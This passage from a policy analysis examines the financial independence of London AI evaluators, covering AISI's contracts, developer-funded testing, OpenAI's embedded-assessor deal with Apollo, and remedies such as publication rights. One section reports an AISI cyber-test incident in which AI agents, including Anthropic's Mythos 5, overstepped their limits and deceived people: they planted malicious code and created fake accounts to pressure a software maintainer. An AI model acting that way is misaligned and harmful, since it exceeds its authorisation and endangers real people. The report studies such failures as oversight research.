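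Nobody has reported an effect on AISI's suppliers, and 17 days was probably too short for a serious one. DSIT allows itself up to 30 days to pay an invoice. Even if a customer worth 50% of the invented organisation's income had stopped all payments for 17 days, the organisation would have lost about £70,000, or 9% of its reserves. Most suppliers would have lost less. A firm can write test questions without an unreleased model, and Prolific can recruit people for studies of models already on sale. Suppliers that test new models under a call-off contract would be the most exposed, because AISI could delay their next order without breaking any promise.

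In a longer dispute, AISI's suppliers would still have contracts, but they would be testing models that the public was already using, and AISI would have less reason to order more tests.

Apollo Research has its own access to developers' models. It lists assessments of Meta's Muse Spark in May 2026 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in July, the second of which included pre-release versions. Its agreements with developers could therefore have given it a model that AISI lacked, but they would not have protected it from a broader American restriction. Earlier in 2026, Stan notes, the US government stopped Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI models*, described the administration as dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Finding more customers would not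 exempt a London evaluator from a rule based on nationality.

### The testing incident of August 2026

The other interruption that year came from AISI itself, which found in July 2026 that AI agents had acted against real people during its cyber tests. Its researchers had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack by trying to plant malicious code in software that others would install. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that the model submitted the code and created fake accounts to press the software's maintainer into accepting it. AISI found no real-world harm. Stokel-Walker reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that agents running on OpenAI's models also took unauthorised actions.

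AISI made the incident public in August and paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. With help from the National Cyber Security Centre, it tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them. On 1 October it announced that it could resume most evaluations (AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026)). The White House's request remained in force for about another ten days, during which AISI had no assurance of receiving new American models to test.

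This pause lasted nearly two months, much longer than the access dispute, but covered only part of AISI's work. No supplier has said it lost an order. Rethink Priorities' partnership on cyber and autonomous capabilities was the most likely to suffer, if work under it was still going on that summer. If the customer stopped all payments for two months, the worst case, the invented organisation would lose £250,000, a third of its reserves, if that customer provided 50% of its income, and £100,000 if it provided 20%.

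The pause may also have created work, since AISI had to redesign its tests and might have needed outside help. But a supplier that did nothing wrong could still lose income because of its customer's mistake. A second customer would only partly remove that risk. AISI described its incident as one of several across the sector, and if a similar accident led the developers to stop their tests too, an evaluator could lose several customers at once.

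### Money from donors and developers

An organisation that wants to rely less on AISI has to rely more on somebody else. Philanthropists often pay for general costs, which leaves the recipient free to choose its projects. But a donor can be just as dominant as a government. On the assumptions in the table above, Open Philanthropy would supply at least 87% of CLTR's income. Fundraising also takes effort. At the end of 2024 Apollo Research was still looking for donors who would commit a seven-figure sum every year, and fundraising was taking its leaders' time away from technical work and management.

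Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, together with several philanthropists, have provided more than $10 million to the AI Safety Fund. Grants in Apollo's round averaged about $450,000, and Faculty received one for automated tests of biological risks. The fund has since become less separate from the companies. The Meridian Institute, a nonprofit, ran it at first, but when Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was winding down, the Frontier Model Forum, which the same four companies founded, took over. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrowly defined projects.

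Developers also hire evaluators directly. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in cash or model credits, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Some refuse the money on principle. Payment never depends on a test's result, but an evaluator that hopes to test the next model still has a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

In 2025 OpenAI published extracts from its contracts with assessors, and the terms gave the company a good deal of control. An assessor could use its own work in non-commercial research but needed written approval before publishing. The assessor also had to keep the contract terms confidential, so it could not easily tell readers what it had agreed to leave out. OpenAI said it reviewed papers for confidentiality and factual accuracy.

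A year later Apollo obtained better terms. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, whose staff will work as "embedded assessors" (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Six people from Apollo will spend four months inside the company investigating whether its models try to subvert the mechanisms that keep them aligned and controlled. They will look at training, evaluations and the company's internal use of the models (Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026)).

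Apollo will publish two reports. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's description of the rules. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It cannot publish what OpenAI employees say in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may tell readers about the refusal.

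| Arrangement | Control over publication |
| --- | --- |
| RAND Europe's contract with DSIT | DSIT decides whether and how to publish |
| AISI grants | AISI sets restrictions case by case |
| OpenAI's contract extracts from 2025 | OpenAI must approve in writing |
| Apollo's 2026 pilot with OpenAI | Apollo publishes, OpenAI may request limited redactions, and Apollo may explain their effect |

On paper, Apollo has more freedom to publish findings about OpenAI than RAND Europe has to publish work it did for AISI. The comparison is a little unfair to DSIT, because RAND Europe was studying risks to systems such as power and water, and attackers could exploit some of its findings. But DSIT could give up its right to block a whole report and still protect such details with a right to redact them.

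Redaction can also be extensive. The MP Liam Byrne told Burnham at a committee hearing that Anthropic had recently removed much of an evaluator's evidence on how it uses AI to keep AI safe (Byrne 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). A right to describe the missing evidence is useful, but readers still cannot check the conclusion themselves.

Access is the weaker part of the OpenAI deal. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers the same access as employees, and many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of that (NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). Mowshowitz agreed, although he welcomed the choice of assessors. Seven weeks before the announcement, Apollo had argued that meaningful external testing needs employee-equivalent access, partly because serious dangers can arise while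 a company is using a model internally, long before release (Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026)). Apollo then accepted narrower access. This may have been a sensible first step, since it could not have forced OpenAI to offer more. It also shows that a developer has bargaining power because no other customer can supply access to its models.

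A developer can try to buy its evaluator. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The British government has never needed to make such an offer, and Faculty lost its independence when a consultancy bought it.

### A public customer as a counterweight

An evaluator paid only by AI companies depends on the organisations it judges, which is why Apollo's founders preferred philanthropic or public money in 2023. AISI does not sell a model, so a bad result costs it no revenue, and discovering dangerous abilities is part of its job. By this argument, government income makes an evaluator more independent, even though it creates another dependence.

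If the invented organisation, for example, got 60% of its income from one developer and that developer left, the organisation's reserves would last five months. If a government contract replaced a third of the developer's business, the developer's share would drop to 40%, and the reserves would last seven and a half months if the developer then left. Losing the developer would do the organisation a little less financial harm, so it would find it easier to publish an unwelcome result.

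AISI is an imperfect counterweight to the developers because it needs their goodwill too. It has no power to make them hand over a model, and it accepted OpenAI's money for the Alignment Project. An evaluator that embarrassed a developer might worry about AISI's reaction as well as the developer's. The two customers' interests still differ a good deal, since AISI must answer to ministers if it misses a danger, while developers have to justify product delays to investors.

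The size of the payments matters more than the motives. Government income can offset an evaluator's dependence on other clients only if it is large enough to replace some of the business lost from them, and AISI's known payments to London evaluators are mostly too small to do that. For Apollo, too little government income may threaten its independence more than too much would.

### Remedies and what they would cost

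A cap on the share of income from any one customer would stop that customer from becoming too important, and British financial auditors already work under similar limits. With a cap of 25%, the invented organisation could earn at most £750,000 from AISI, and its reserves would last a year if AISI left. But the cap would disadvantage small groups, because an organisation would need a total income of at least £1.2 million to accept a £300,000 contract. A group with £500,000 from other sources would have to refuse the work or find another £400,000 first, while a large consultancy could easily stay under the cap. AISI would then buy even less from independent safety organisations than it does now.

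Publishing contracts is much cheaper. DSIT already publishes many of them, but it could do so promptly, describe the work properly and name the subcontractors and sponsored projects that carry it out. Organisations could also publish the share of their income that comes from each large customer. Some would object to revealing their prices, and DSIT would have to withhold details that might help a developer train its models for a test. Disclosure would let readers judge a report with its author's finances in mind and would settle whether Apollo worked on the 2025 partnership, but it would not make anyone less dependent.

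A guaranteed right to publish would do more to protect independence. DSIT could let suppliers release their findings after a fixed period, subject to security redactions, and let them explain what DSIT had removed. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI could serve as a model. Officials would have to spend time reviewing reports, and a careless redaction could expose a private test or a weakness in a power station. Developers might also give AISI access to fewer models if they feared publicity, which is a real drawback while access remains voluntary.

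Selling to several governments would protect an organisation from a budget cut by one of them. Apollo has already advised public bodies abroad, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten other countries with institutes like AISI. But each government has its own procurement rules, and some will want cleared staff or an office in the country. In a group of ten, the paperwork could easily take up one person's time. These governments would also be less independent of each other than they seem, because they all want access to models from the same few companies, most of them under American jurisdiction.

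The last remedy is to supervise the evaluators, much as regulators inspect the firms that audit company accounts. An inspector could compare an evaluator's published conclusions with its working papers, check for conflicts of interest and ask why it dropped a finding. Such inspections would catch a lenient test that disclosure would miss. They would also be expensive, because inspectors would need to understand frontier testing, and most people with that expertise already work for AISI, the developers or the evaluators. Officials concluded in 2025 that the field had too few technical standards for accreditation, so early inspectors would often have to rely on their own judgement alone.

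Who supervises the evaluators matters as much as the budget for supervision. If AISI bought evaluations, set certification requirements and inspected the evaluators, an organisation that fell out with it could lose its customer and its licence together. A separate supervisor would avoid this. A levy on developers could fund it without letting any company choose its inspector, though the levy would need a new law.

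Publication rights and fuller disclosure look like the best options at present, because they address the weaknesses in DSIT's contracts and would place little burden on suppliers. A strict income cap looks less useful, because it would mostly address a problem that London's organisations are not known to have.

### Whether demand is likely to grow

AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, gave ministers a strong reason to buy more safety work when they wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November 2026. In passages that Burnham read to a parliamentary committee the next day, they warned that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this appeared to be speeding up development. They believed, with great uncertainty, that on the present course "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". They also saw no reliable evidence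 that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

Burnham responded with four principles for an agreement among the G20 countries, whose presidency Britain holds in 2027. One was that independent experts should be able to check whether developers are managing risks effectively, and he suggested they might work inside the companies. Together with the £120 million the Treasury had already added in October, this makes government demand for testing fairly likely to grow.

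London's independent organisations are much less certain to benefit. None of the £18.7 million in published contracts that began in 2025 went to London's evaluators or policy institutes. If AISI doubled its spending in the same pattern, they would still get only small unpublished orders like Arcadia's. AISI might also hire more of its own staff. Cavanaugh and Camilleri see growing competition from other public bodies and American nonprofits. Apollo was the only London organisation among OpenAI's four embedded assessors.

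Embedded checks could also make evaluators depend on the government for approval rather than income. If a future law required developers to admit independent experts, the state might approve the evaluators while the companies paid them. Officials could then end an evaluator's business by withdrawing their approval, even though its accounts would show no government income.
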